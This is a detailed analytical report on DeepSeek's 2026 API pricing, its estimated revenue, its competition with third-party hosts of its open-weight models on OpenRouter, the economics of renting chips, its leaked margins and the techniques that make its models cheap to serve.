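Developers had several ways to spend less without leaving DeepSeek. V4 has three reasoning settings, and the lowest saves output tokens on simple jobs. Overnight work costs half as much. Flash costs a third as much as V4-Pro at August prices, and after 10 September the bug fix cost about a fifth as much on V4.1-Flash as on V4-Pro. One developer told 刘 that V4-Pro was no longer good value at peak prices. Complaints like this lead developers to switch models more often than to close their accounts.

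The reseller APIYI, which sells developers access to DeepSeek's models, stayed a customer after the announcement and raised its own prices to DeepSeek's peak level at all hours. When explaining the increase, APIYI (2026) advised its users to choose Flash unless they needed Pro, keep outputs shorter and rely more on caching. If users followed that advice, APIYI would have bought fewer tokens or cheaper ones from DeepSeek.

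APIYI also argued that DeepSeek raised prices because it was short of computing capacity. DeepSeek limits an account to 500 simultaneous requests on V4-Pro and 2,500 on V4-Flash, and APIYI sends its overflow to more expensive suppliers during busy hours. DeepSeek gave a similar but vaguer reason for peak pricing, saying it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably. If its computers were already full in July, the number of tokens sold could not have grown much at any price, even if demand was strong and customers stayed. This explanation is the most favorable to the company, because sales could start growing again as soon as it had more capacity or a more efficient model, which V4.1-Flash is supposed to be.

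The best evidence for Liang's claim is DeepSeek's decision to keep V4-Pro. At peak hours the bug fix costs 1.98 yuan on V4-Pro and 0.42 on V4.1-Flash, so the customers who objected to the switch were asking to keep paying almost five times as much. Some had good reasons. V4-Pro scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, against 36.8 for V4.1-Flash, in results that Yotta Labs took from DeepSeek. Others may have wanted more than four days to test a replacement. DeepSeek did not reveal how many customers had complained, and a few large accounts could have been enough to make it keep the model.

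It was also early to tell, because at most five weeks passed between the price rise and the investor meeting. Switching is technically easy, but a company that has built a product on one model will want to test the alternatives first. An investor would learn more from the number of tokens DeepSeek sold each month to customers who were already buying in July, a figure the company must have.

### DeepSeek's prices against its rivals'

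DeepSeek's models were still among the cheapest major language models after the rise, according to 张. That is true of Flash, but its price advantage over OpenAI's cheapest models is now small. On 30 July, less than three weeks before DeepSeek's rise, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 22 September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The price of its Luna models fell tenfold for input and twelvefold for output in eight weeks.

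The table compares GPT-6 Luna with DeepSeek's two models on the bug fix from earlier, using DeepSeek's dollar prices.

| Dollars per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.031 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $0.042 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.062 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $0.145 |
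| V4-Pro, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $0.290 |

An agent costs less to run on V4.1-Flash than on Luna outside peak hours, but more during the Chinese business day. The off-peak advantage comes entirely from cached input, so Luna is cheaper at any hour for summarizing a new document, which involves almost no cache hits. Before August, the bug fix would have cost 2.4 cents on V4-Flash, well below Luna's price.

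The price per token only partly determines the cost of a finished job, because models differ in how many tokens they need and how often they fail. A cheaper model may cost more overall if it needs a second attempt. DeepSeek's October update shortened Flash's answers, which lowers both the customer's bill and DeepSeek's revenue per job without any change to the price list.

V4-Pro is in a more difficult position. In August the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ninth among all models. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, it came second among open models, behind Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A developer quoted by 刘 said the price rise had brought DeepSeek's prices level with those of comparable models. In the cheaper class, Yotta Labs put GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese competitor Zhipu, slightly ahead of V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's index, 42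 to 40, though DeepSeek's model was twice as fast. DeepSeek also competes with other companies that sell access to its open models. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) found that some of them charge less than DeepSeek for new input and output.

### How long a higher price can last

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. If V4-Pro's peak prices were exactly competitive on 17 August and DeepSeek left them unchanged, they would be 4.5 times too high by the middle of March 2027. The off-peak increase in the output price would be out of line in just under four months.

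Price declines vary widely around the average. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. For DeepSeek, the size of the decline depends heavily on the starting price. The company rates V4.1-Flash above V4-Pro for coding agents, and the bug fix costs 9 to 18 times less on V4.1-Flash than it did on V4-Pro at launch in April. Compared with V4-Pro's price after the spring discount, it costs half as much off-peak and the same at peak.

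When a better model comes out at the old price, many customers buy it instead of paying less for the same benchmark score, so the seller's revenue per token holds up. DeepSeek can therefore keep its prices high as long as it keeps releasing better models than its competitors sell at the same price. It can't do so by continuing to sell V4-Pro at 27 yuan, and Yotta Labs found no release date for a V4.1-Pro in October.

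If DeepSeek had to cut its prices as fast as Epoch AI's rate of decline, customers would have to give its models 13 times as much work in a year to keep revenue at $1 billion. Use of its models on OpenRouter has grown faster than that, rising about 34-fold between January and late July. But prices were very low in those months, and use appears to have grown much more slowly when prices rose in August.

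The September price cut may already have reduced DeepSeek's annual revenue below the $1 billion that investors heard. If Liang's figure was based on days before 10 September and half of DeepSeek's revenue came from Flash, the same usage at the new prices would bring in about $815 million a year. Use of both models would then have to grow by about 23% to bring revenue back to $1 billion.

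## Usage data: why customers pay for a model they could run themselves

A customer who dislikes DeepSeek's prices can keep the model and change the seller. Sceptics of the 500 billion yuan valuation build an argument on this:

1. DeepSeek gives its weights away.
2. Any cloud company can therefore host the models and sell access to them.
3. Competition between hosts pushes the price down to the cost of running the model.
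4. DeepSeek therefore keeps no profit.

DeepSeek's weights are free, and dozens of companies host them, but running the same model costs some hosts more than others.

### What the licence allows

DeepSeek's model card for V4 puts the weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. Companies that host the model owe DeepSeek no royalty. Separate terms of service apply to DeepSeek's API customers. The August release of V4-Pro has the same licence, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes the model as ready for commercial use. DeepSeek could publish its next model on stricter terms or keep it private, but that would not affect existing copies of V4.

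In late November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* listed 17 hosts for V4-Pro. OpenRouter's page for the September version of V4.1-Flash listed 29, including Google, Alibaba and Baidu. DeepSeek was not among them because it had moved its own API to an updated version on 17 October. Customers who prefer the September version can keep using it as long as someone hosts it, but DeepSeek earns nothing from them.

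DeepSeek gets a short head start with each new model. When the new V4-Pro came out on 12 August, it was available only through the API, but the weights followed soon afterwards, according to an update in Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). DeepSeek was the only OpenRouter host for the October Flash on its release day, although OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) already linked to the weights. From 19 to 25 October, users sent that version about 34 trillion tokens, of which DeepSeek processed at most 10.6 trillion. Other hosts had taken two thirds of the traffic within nine days of the release.

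### DeepSeek's share of its own traffic

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model and each host processes. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) records the host figures daily. The totals for V4.1-Flash in the table come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* and 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026).

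| Week of 2026 | V4.1-Flash, all hosts (trillion tokens) | Processed by DeepSeek (trillion tokens) | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 41.0 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 19–25 October | 51.6 | 10.6 | 21% |
| 26 October–1 November | 63.0 | 15.5 | 25% |
| 16–22 November | 80.4 | 12.7 | 16% |

These shares are very slightly too high because DeepSeek's tokens include a small amount of V4-Pro use. DeepSeek's share was also about a quarter in late July. Therefore, at least three quarters of the use of DeepSeek's main model on OpenRouter in these weeks earned the company no money.

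The share can change quickly. According to 刘's report on the week of 23 to 29 November, the October Flash processed 100 trillion tokens, a record for any model on the platform and almost 40% of the platform's traffic. DeepSeek processed 6.1 trillion of those tokens on 27 November, more than two fifths of the model's daily average.

Three weeks earlier, DeepSeek's traffic had fallen from 3.3 trillion tokens on 4 November to 0.7 trillion the next day, and it stayed below 1 trillion until the 9th. A Yicai headline from 7 November reported another DeepSeek outage and an official average success rate of 91%. OpenRouter can send a request to another host when one fails, so during an outage DeepSeek loses sales that it might have kept if it were the only seller.

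The tokens that went to other hosts would have earned DeepSeek little. On 27 November, OpenRouter customers paid DeepSeek an average of 1.3 cents per million tokens for the October Flash, counting input, output and cache discounts together. Other hosts processed about 68 trillion V4.1-Flash tokens in the week of 16–22 November. At DeepSeek's average price, those tokens would have brought in about $880,000, or $46 million over a year. Hosting all of OpenRouter's V4.1-Flash traffic would therefore have added less than 5% to a $1 billion run rate.

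DeepSeek's share of spending is also much smaller than its share of tokens. 刘 reports that the October Flash accounted for 5.2% of OpenRouter users' spending on writing code, behind five other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22%, although it handles far fewer tokens overall.

### Whose cost sets the price

In June, DeepSeek charged much less for V4 Pro than other hosts did. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared what 15 hosts would charge a customer using 150 million input and 30 million output tokens a month, without caching. DeepSeek charged $91. The next cheapest, Baidu, charged $160, and the most expensive, Io Net, charged $833.

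At DeepSeek's August prices, the same tokens cost $158 off-peak and $317 at peak. The off-peak price had risen almost exactly to Baidu's June level. DeepSeek may not have been aiming for that, but a seller with lower costs than its rivals would want to charge about that much. Competition removes the profits of hosts with ordinary costs but leaves the cheapest host the difference between its costs and theirs. If the next cheapest host needs $160 to break even, a seller that can do the work for $80 can charge $158 and keep about half of it.

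DeepSeek has some advantages that can make it the cheapest host of its own models. A chip running a language model has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, but each read can serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later*, which covers an older generation of models, explains that hosts lower their cost per token by grouping more users together, which makes each user wait longer. A host with steady traffic can keep its groups full, while a small host pays for chips that are partly idle. DeepSeek also designs its models around how it will serve them. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Other hosts have to adapt their software to each design after DeepSeek has finished it.

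The size of this advantage depends on DeepSeek's serving costs, but rivals' prices suggest it is limited. The next table shows what the bug fix from the price comparison above would cost at several hosts' prices, with the same amount of caching. Speeds are in output tokens per second. The hosts' figures are for the September Flash in late November, and DeepSeek's are for the October Flash on its release day, before much traffic arrived.

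| Host | New input ($ per million) | Output ($ per million) | Bug fix | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | 0.006 | 0.50 | $0.022 | 103 |
| CoreWeave | 0.13 | 0.65 | $0.028 | 158 |
| DeepInfra | 0.14 | 0.42 | $0.030 | 88 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.031 | 150 |
| DeepSeek, peak | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.062 | – |
| Together | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.062 | 227 |
| SiliconFlow | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.062 | 48 |
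| Alibaba | 0.21 | 0.84 | $0.084 | 120 |
| Google | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.120 | 77 |

DeepSeek's prices are near the low end outside Chinese office hours and in the middle during them. The same job costs five times as much at Google as at Relace, so prices have not converged on a single cost. Nine hosts charge exactly DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output at all hours, so they seem to use its price list as a reference. Customers do look for bargains. Around 1 December, about two thirds of the September version's tokens went through services that charged 66 cents or less per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter. The rest went through more expensive services, some of which are much faster.

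Competition is at least as strong for V4-Pro. One host was selling it at 81% off in late November, which cuts TokenMonopoly's monthly bill to $60, well below what DeepSeek charged in June. That host may be losing money to win customers, but DeepSeek has to compete with it while the offer lasts.

### What keeps customers at DeepSeek

The cache gives customers a small reason to stay with one host. An agent's saved calculations are on the machines that produced them, so a new host has to reprocess the job's whole history at the full input price. Switching hosts during the bug fix, when its history has reached 100,000 tokens, costs 1.5 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the price of the entire job. The customer can avoid this cost by switching after the job finishes.

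DeepSeek also appears to run its cache well. On 27 November, 98.6% of the input it received for the October Flash was cached, against 95.7% at DeepInfra, its largest rival on OpenRouter for that model. DeepInfra's customers therefore paid the higher price for uncached input on a share of their input three times as large. According to Vantage's figures, DeepInfra was still slightly cheaper overall, at 1.1 cents per million tokens against DeepSeek's 1.3, because it charged much less for output.

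Convenience probably matters more. DeepSeek kept the same model name in its API when it replaced Flash in October, so customers got the new version without changing any code. DoNews gives this as one reason the October version grew so fast. Customers who buy directly from DeepSeek also deal with one supplier and get the search and file functions it added in November.

DeepSeek's agent application, Harness, does less to keep customers than its popularity suggests, because it is free and open source and users can connect it to any host. It was the fourth-largest source of traffic for the September Flash on OpenRouter, with 2.4 trillion tokens, all of which went to DeepSeek's competitors.

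### What happened when DeepSeek raised prices

Vantage's daily figures allow a partial check on Liang's claim that no customers left, because they cover the tokens DeepSeek itself sold through OpenRouter before and after 17 August.

| Period of 2026 | Tokens processed by DeepSeek (trillion) | Estimated billings |
|---|---|---|
| 10–16 August | 3.7 | $182,000 |
| 17–23 August | 1.9 | $211,000 |
| 24–30 August | 2.4 | $167,000 |
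| 31 August–6 September | 2.6 | $165,000 |
| 21–27 September | 3.3 | $117,000 |
| 21–27 November | 23.1 | $372,000 |

DeepSeek lost almost half of its OpenRouter traffic in the first week after it raised prices. The higher prices made up for this at first, but within a week its estimated billings were lower than before the rise. On 10 September, when the cheaper V4.1-Flash was released, its daily traffic rose from 0.19 to 0.53 trillion tokens. In the week that The Information published the $1 billion run rate, DeepSeek's billings through OpenRouter were about a third lower than before the price rise.

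This conflicts with Liang's account only if OpenRouter's customers behave like DeepSeek's other customers. They are the easiest to lose, because the platform shows them all the hosts side by side and can choose a cheaper one automatically, whereas moving a direct account takes more work. The fall in traffic supports the earlier estimate that higher prices, not heavier use, produced most of the revenue growth between July and September.

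The November figures are more encouraging for investors. Between late September and late November, DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic grew sevenfold and its estimated billings more than tripled. Revenue per token fell by more than half, as agents with very high cache rates made up a larger share of the traffic. If direct sales had grown at the same pace, the run rate would now be above $3 billion, but no leaked figure or company statement supports that.

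### How little of the business this covers

OpenRouter accounts for a very small part of DeepSeek's revenue. Estimated billings for 21–27 September come to about $6 million a year, or 0.6% of the run rate Liang gave investors, and those for late November come to about $19 million a year. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue must therefore come from customers who don't appear in these data.

Vantage's overall ranking of hosts gives a much higher figure for DeepSeek, $356 million a year. Vantage's *Methodology* explains that the ranking uses list prices and ignores cache discounts. These discounts greatly reduce DeepSeek's billings because almost all of its input is cached. Its estimated billings on 27 November were $974,500 at list prices and $83,900 at the prices customers paid.

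Liu points out that OpenRouter's statistics leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. They therefore exclude all of DeepSeek's direct customers, including those in China, and people who buy its models directly from Alibaba, Baidu or another cloud company. Counting DeepSeek's direct customers would raise its share of the paid use of its models, while counting the cloud companies' customers would lower it, so the true share could be well above or below a quarter.

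Direct customers probably pay much more per token than OpenRouter's do. At 1.3 cents per million tokens, DeepSeek would need to process about 210 trillion tokens a day to earn $1 billion a year, almost six times OpenRouter's total daily traffic in late November. At the 18 cents per million that OpenRouter users paid DeepSeek for V4-Pro, it would need only about 15 trillion. The reported revenue would make more sense if direct customers used more V4-Pro, worked more in peak hours and cached less.

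### When renting chips is cheaper

A large customer can also run the model on rented chips instead of paying a host. V4-Pro's weights take up 893 gigabytes, and FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* includes a command for running it on four chips. If each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and rents for $5 an hour, four of them cost $14,600 for a month of 730 hours, or about 98,000 yuan. Dividing this by DeepSeek's price for the bug fix gives the monthly number of jobs at which renting the chips costs the same as paying DeepSeek.

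| DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro | Cost per bug fix (yuan) | Break-even jobs per month | Tokens per month | Output speed needed, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August | 0.42 | 233,000 | 583 billion | 1,780 per second |
| After, off-peak | 0.99 | 99,000 | 248 billion | 750 per second |
| After, peak | 1.98 | 49,500 | 124 billion | 380 per second |

The price rise cut the break-even volume by more than half for off-peak work and by almost four fifths for peak work, but the volumes are still large. At 60 tokens a second per reply, the chips need to generate about 13 replies at once, nonstop all month, to match DeepSeek's off-peak price, compared with about 30 before August.

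A company whose staff work only during Chinese peak hours can break even on fewer jobs, but it pays for chips that stand idle for almost four fifths of the week. To break even, it would have to fit 49,500 jobs into about 152 hours, which takes roughly 1,800 output tokens a second. Before the price rise, the chips would have had to run that fast around the clock. If four chips can't keep up, the company has to rent eight, which doubles the break-even volume. Renting a spare set in case of breakdowns has the same effect. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the engineers who look after the system.

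Cheaper sellers further weaken the case for renting chips. The host with the 81% discount would do the bug fix for about 0.36 yuan, so renting would break even at 270,000 jobs a month, more than before DeepSeek raised its prices. A customer happy with V4.1-Flash could buy the job from DeepSeek off-peak for 0.21 yuan, and would need 467,000 jobs a month to justify renting chips for V4-Pro. Most customers who found V4-Pro too expensive in August would have saved more by switching hosts or models than by renting chips. Those with strict rules about where their data goes may rent chips anyway.

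### What DeepSeek gets for free weights

The clearest benefit is adoption. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026) analysed more than 450 trillion tokens from January to mid-June. DeepSeek's share of the platform's tokens fell from 9% in January to 5% as agents became popular, then rose to 18% by June after V4 came out. By then, hobbyists were sending nearly a third of their tokens to DeepSeek's models. Spending on the models did not rise nearly as much, because they were so cheap.

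Some of those users presumably became direct customers later, but only DeepSeek could count them. The V4.1-Flash traffic that went to other hosts on OpenRouter was worth about $46 million a year at DeepSeek's prices. If free weights account for a twentieth of a $1 billion run rate, they bring in $50 million a year, slightly more than that. This rough comparison omits whatever DeepSeek loses to Chinese cloud companies, which could be several times the $46 million.

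Outsiders also improve the software that runs the models. The guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models efficiently, includes settings and hardware tests for V4.1-Flash. Such work saves DeepSeek some engineering, but the saving is modest for a company this size. Twenty engineers at 2 million yuan each would cost 40 million yuan a year, about $6 million.

Recruitment may be worth more than that, since researchers often want others to read and use their work. Nobody outside the company can estimate its value, and stock options may matter more to researchers.

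### Limits on who can buy

A government can restrict DeepSeek's API, its weights or both, with very different effects on its revenue. If a government forbids companies to send data to DeepSeek's servers, customers there can still run the same model through Google or Together, but DeepSeek is no longer paid. A ban on the weights also stops those hosts from offering the model, but it directly costs DeepSeek little revenue because DeepSeek earned nothing from them.

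On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk and warning that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not law, but if adopted they would affect a contractor even if it ran the model on its own computers in the United States.

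On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

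The accusation does not stop anyone from paying for DeepSeek's API or downloading its weights, but it could have a larger effect on future models. If DeepSeek has relied heavily on distillation and American developers block it, the company's next models will cost more to train or improve more slowly. DeepSeek will then have less to offer customers who can already get its current models elsewhere.

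## Costs and margins: technical disclosures and leaked accounts

Competition from other hosts does less damage to a company with very low costs, and accounts leaked in August suggest that DeepSeek is such a company. From January to July 2026, its gross margin was 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% overall, according to 张, citing The Information. It still lost 715 million yuan in those seven months, after losing 935 million in all of 2025.

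### An income statement from the leaked figures

The revenue of 475 million yuan, the two margins and the loss are enough to reconstruct a rough income statement. This reconstruction assumes that all the revenue came from the API, which is nearly true.

| January to July 2026 | Million yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 | Leaked |
| Direct cost of API sales | −81 | 17.1% of revenue |
| Other direct costs | −182 | Difference between the two margins |
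| Gross profit | 212 | 44.6% of revenue |
| All other costs, less any other income | −927 | Whatever is needed to reach the loss |
| Net loss | −715 | Leaked |

The 182 million yuan is more than twice what DeepSeek spent on serving paying customers. It probably went to the free chatbot, although nobody with access to the accounts has confirmed this. The amount is at least plausible. Divided among 130 million monthly users over seven months, it comes to 0.20 yuan (3 cents) per user per month. If a typical question takes 2,000 tokens of new input and 800 of output, an API customer using V4-Pro would have paid about 0.011 yuan for it before August, and at the API's margin it would have cost DeepSeek about 0.002 yuan. The 0.20 yuan would then cover about 110 questions a month, or three or four a day.

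The API margin also depends on how DeepSeek's accountants divide the cost of machines that serve both the API and the chatbot. Charging more of that cost to the chatbot makes the API look more profitable but doesn't change the overall margin, so the overall margin is safer to rely on.

DeepSeek's margin for the whole company is 44.6%, slightly better than OpenAI's 39% for the first quarter of 2026 and well below the 63% that Anthropic expects for the year. 张 concluded that DeepSeek was well ahead by comparing those two whole-company figures with its 82.9% margin, which does not cover the whole company. Even the comparison using 44.6% is rough, because companies account for free users differently. The coding tool Cursor had a gross margin of −23% in one quarter, or −31% with inference for all its free users included, according to figures from The Information in 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*.

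According to 张, The Information's sources said in July only that the margin on access to V4 was above 50%. That is compatible with 82.9%, but it is an oddly low figure to give. V4 came out in late April, and if revenue doubled every month, nearly 90% of the seven-month total came in from May onwards. In that case, V4's own margin must have been at least 80% for the average to reach 82.9%. The July sources may have been giving a safe lower limit or including costs that the August figure leaves out.

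DeepSeek's average monthly loss rose by almost a third, from about 78 million yuan in 2025 to 102 million in 2026. Zhang also described the loss as narrowing, but the 2026 total was smaller only because it covered seven months instead of twelve.

### Why a very large model can be cheap to run

A language model processes its input many tokens at a time, then generates its output one token at a time. Both steps take arithmetic and memory, and DeepSeek has found ways to use less of each.

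The largest saving in arithmetic comes from a design called *mixture of experts*. Most of the model's parameters belong to small sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each layer of V4-Pro, a router picks 6 of 384 experts for the token, and one more expert processes every token. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, V4-Pro therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, for any one token. The other 97% still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

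Long texts also make the model more expensive to run. To generate each word, the model uses the earlier ones through a mechanism called *attention*. It stores a set of numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This stored context grows with the conversation and fills the chip's fast memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

DeepSeek has reduced the stored context in several steps:

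- V3 and R1, its main models in early 2025, use *latent attention*, which keeps a short compressed version of each token's numbers. It shrinks the stored context by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).
- V3.2 added *sparse attention*. A small, cheap component gives every earlier token a relevance score, and the main attention mechanism then reads only the highest-scoring ones, as DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).
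- V4 combines both ideas. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and read only the most relevant entries. The layers between them merge every 128 tokens into one and read everything. All of them also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's selective layers read 1,024 of 250,000 entries, while its other layers read about 7,800. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its stored context, even though it uses more parameters for each token. The estimates for the smaller V4-Flash are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller in short texts, where attention accounts for much less of the computation.

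V4.1-Flash cut the stored context again, to 890 bytes per token, which DeepSeek says is 1/437 of what its first model needed. The bug fix from the earlier price comparisons ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, which takes up 89 megabytes on V4.1-Flash. At the first model's rate it would have needed 39 gigabytes, and a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory could have held only seven such jobs, even with no room left for the model.

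A small stored context also makes cache hits cheaper, because DeepSeek has less data to save to disk and reload. The uncompressed numbers for recent tokens are awkward to save because they take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. V4-Flash can leave them out and rebuild them by reprocessing roughly the last 5,500 tokens. V4.1-Flash approximates them by reprocessing only one layer's window of recent tokens, with negligible loss of quality in DeepSeek's tests. It also sends most new input through only half of its layers, which nearly halves the cost of reading uncached text.

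The last saving comes from *batching*, which groups requests so that one reading of the weights serves many users. Mixture of experts makes this harder because it spreads the tokens across many experts. Each of V4-Pro's 384 experts receives on average one token in 64, so giving each expert 100 tokens takes a batch of 6,400. Each user's reply advances one token at a time, so a batch that large requires thousands of people using the model at once.

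DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips and pools requests to fill its batches, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* described for V3 and R1. For V4.1-Flash, groups of 64 to 128 chips generate the output while ordinary eight-chip servers process the input, according to 腾讯科技. With this setup, the chips have to exchange a lot of data, which V4's software sends while they are calculating. This overlap made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in DeepSeek's tests.

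### The 545% disclosure of 2025

DeepSeek first disclosed its serving costs on 1 March 2025, in the theoretical calculation mentioned earlier. The calculation covered a day of traffic on V3 and R1, including the free chatbot. The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek priced all the tokens at R1's rates, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists in full.

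| One day in February 2025 | Tokens (billion) | R1 price ($ per million) | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | 0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 | 0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | 2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

The work took an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the servers cost $87,072 a day. The theoretical profit was about $475,000 a day, or 545% of the cost.

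A cost-profit ratio divides profit by cost, but headlines often treated it as a margin, which divides profit by revenue and can never exceed 100%. The figures behind the ratio give a gross margin of 84.5%, close to the 82.9% on API sales in 2026.

The similarity is mostly a coincidence. DeepSeek's 2025 calculation assigned revenue to traffic that mostly earned nothing. Analytics Vidhya lists three reasons actual revenue was lower: V3 cost much less than R1, only part of the traffic was paid, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Based on the leaked accounts, 2025 revenue was about 47.5 million yuan, or $19,400 a day. This is 3.4% of the theoretical figure and less than a quarter of the $87,072 a day that the servers would have cost to rent. February 2025 was unusually busy, so the server bill was probably lower at other times, but DeepSeek almost certainly spent more serving its users that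 year than it received from them.

From January to July 2026, direct costs averaged about $185,000 a day, roughly twice the February 2025 level. Revenue averaged $334,000 a day, 17 times the 2025 average. DeepSeek already had something close to its present cost structure in 2025, but it lacked paying customers.

### The $38 disclosure of 2026

DeepSeek published a second set of figures on 20 October 2026, together with DeepInfer, the software that runs its models. 刘 (2026) reported in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* that one of its clusters was processing 155 trillion tokens a day with V4.1-Flash, which came to $38 in revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices. That was nearly three times the 2025 figure of about $13, even though the price of output had fallen from $2.19 to $0.60 per million tokens. However, DeepSeek may now be using more powerful chips.

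This is again the revenue DeepSeek would earn if customers paid for all the tokens. 腾讯科技 notes that DeepSeek did not fully disclose which hardware it used, what the cluster cost or how much of the traffic was paid.

An investment researcher who posts as Zephyr used the $38 to estimate a margin of 84.2% to 96.1%, assuming that a chip costs between $1.50 and $6 an hour, as 龙 reported in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. The range reflects assumptions about rent more than evidence about DeepSeek. At $10 an hour, the figure 腾讯科技 uses as an example, the margin would be 74%.

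The bug fix helps explain why the margin is so high. According to 龙, DeepSeek's benchmark speeds for one chip are 80,000 tokens of new input or 16,000 tokens of output per second. The job has 80,000 tokens of new input, which take one second, and 20,000 tokens of output, which take 1.25 seconds. Real traffic runs at about 80% of benchmark speed, so the agent's 50-step job uses about 2.8 seconds of one chip's time. At $5 an hour, that costs 0.4 cents, and DeepSeek charges 3.1 cents for it off-peak. The calculation leaves out the small per-token cost of storing and loading the cached input.

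The disclosure also allows a rough check of DeepSeek's revenue. If the cluster's traffic had the same token mix as the bug fix, 155 trillion tokens a day would be worth about $1.9 million, or $700 million a year, and the cluster would have about 2,100 chips. The revenue figure may be too high because some of that traffic probably came from the free chatbot, but it also uses only off-peak prices and leaves out V4-Pro. A run rate of about $1 billion in the autumn is plausible given these numbers, though a different token mix would change the estimate considerably.

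The leaked accounts end in July, so they show margins before the August price rise. Customers were then paying 0.42 yuan for the bug fix on V4-Pro, which cost DeepSeek about 0.07 yuan at a margin of 82.9%. If the cost stayed the same, the margin on that job rose to 93% off-peak and 96% at peak. DeepSeek could therefore cut prices a long way before losing money on each sale. Its competitors may soon be able to cut prices further too, because DeepInfer is free to use. 刘 notes that other hosts still have to build some parts themselves, including the cache system and the software that balances work between machines.

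### What gross margin leaves out

DeepSeek's gross profit from January to July was 212 million yuan, and its other costs were more than four times as large. Most of those costs were probably for training. According to 张's report on the September investor meeting, DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and less than 30% for inference.

If the same split applied earlier in the year, with direct costs of 263 million yuan paying for 30% of the computing, the other 70% would have cost about 614 million. That would leave 313 million of the 927 million yuan for salaries, offices and everything else. For a company of about 300 people, that is roughly 1 million yuan per person over seven months, which is high but believable for sought-after AI researchers.

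American developers divide their computing spending more evenly than DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $8 billion on inference, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, according to 腾讯科技. DeepSeek's split is unsurprising for a laboratory that only recently started selling much. It also helps the API margin. The Decoder reported that in 2025 DeepSeek used all its servers for inference during busy hours and moved some to research at night. A company that only hosts models has no research to run on idle servers, so it must cover their cost from customer revenue.

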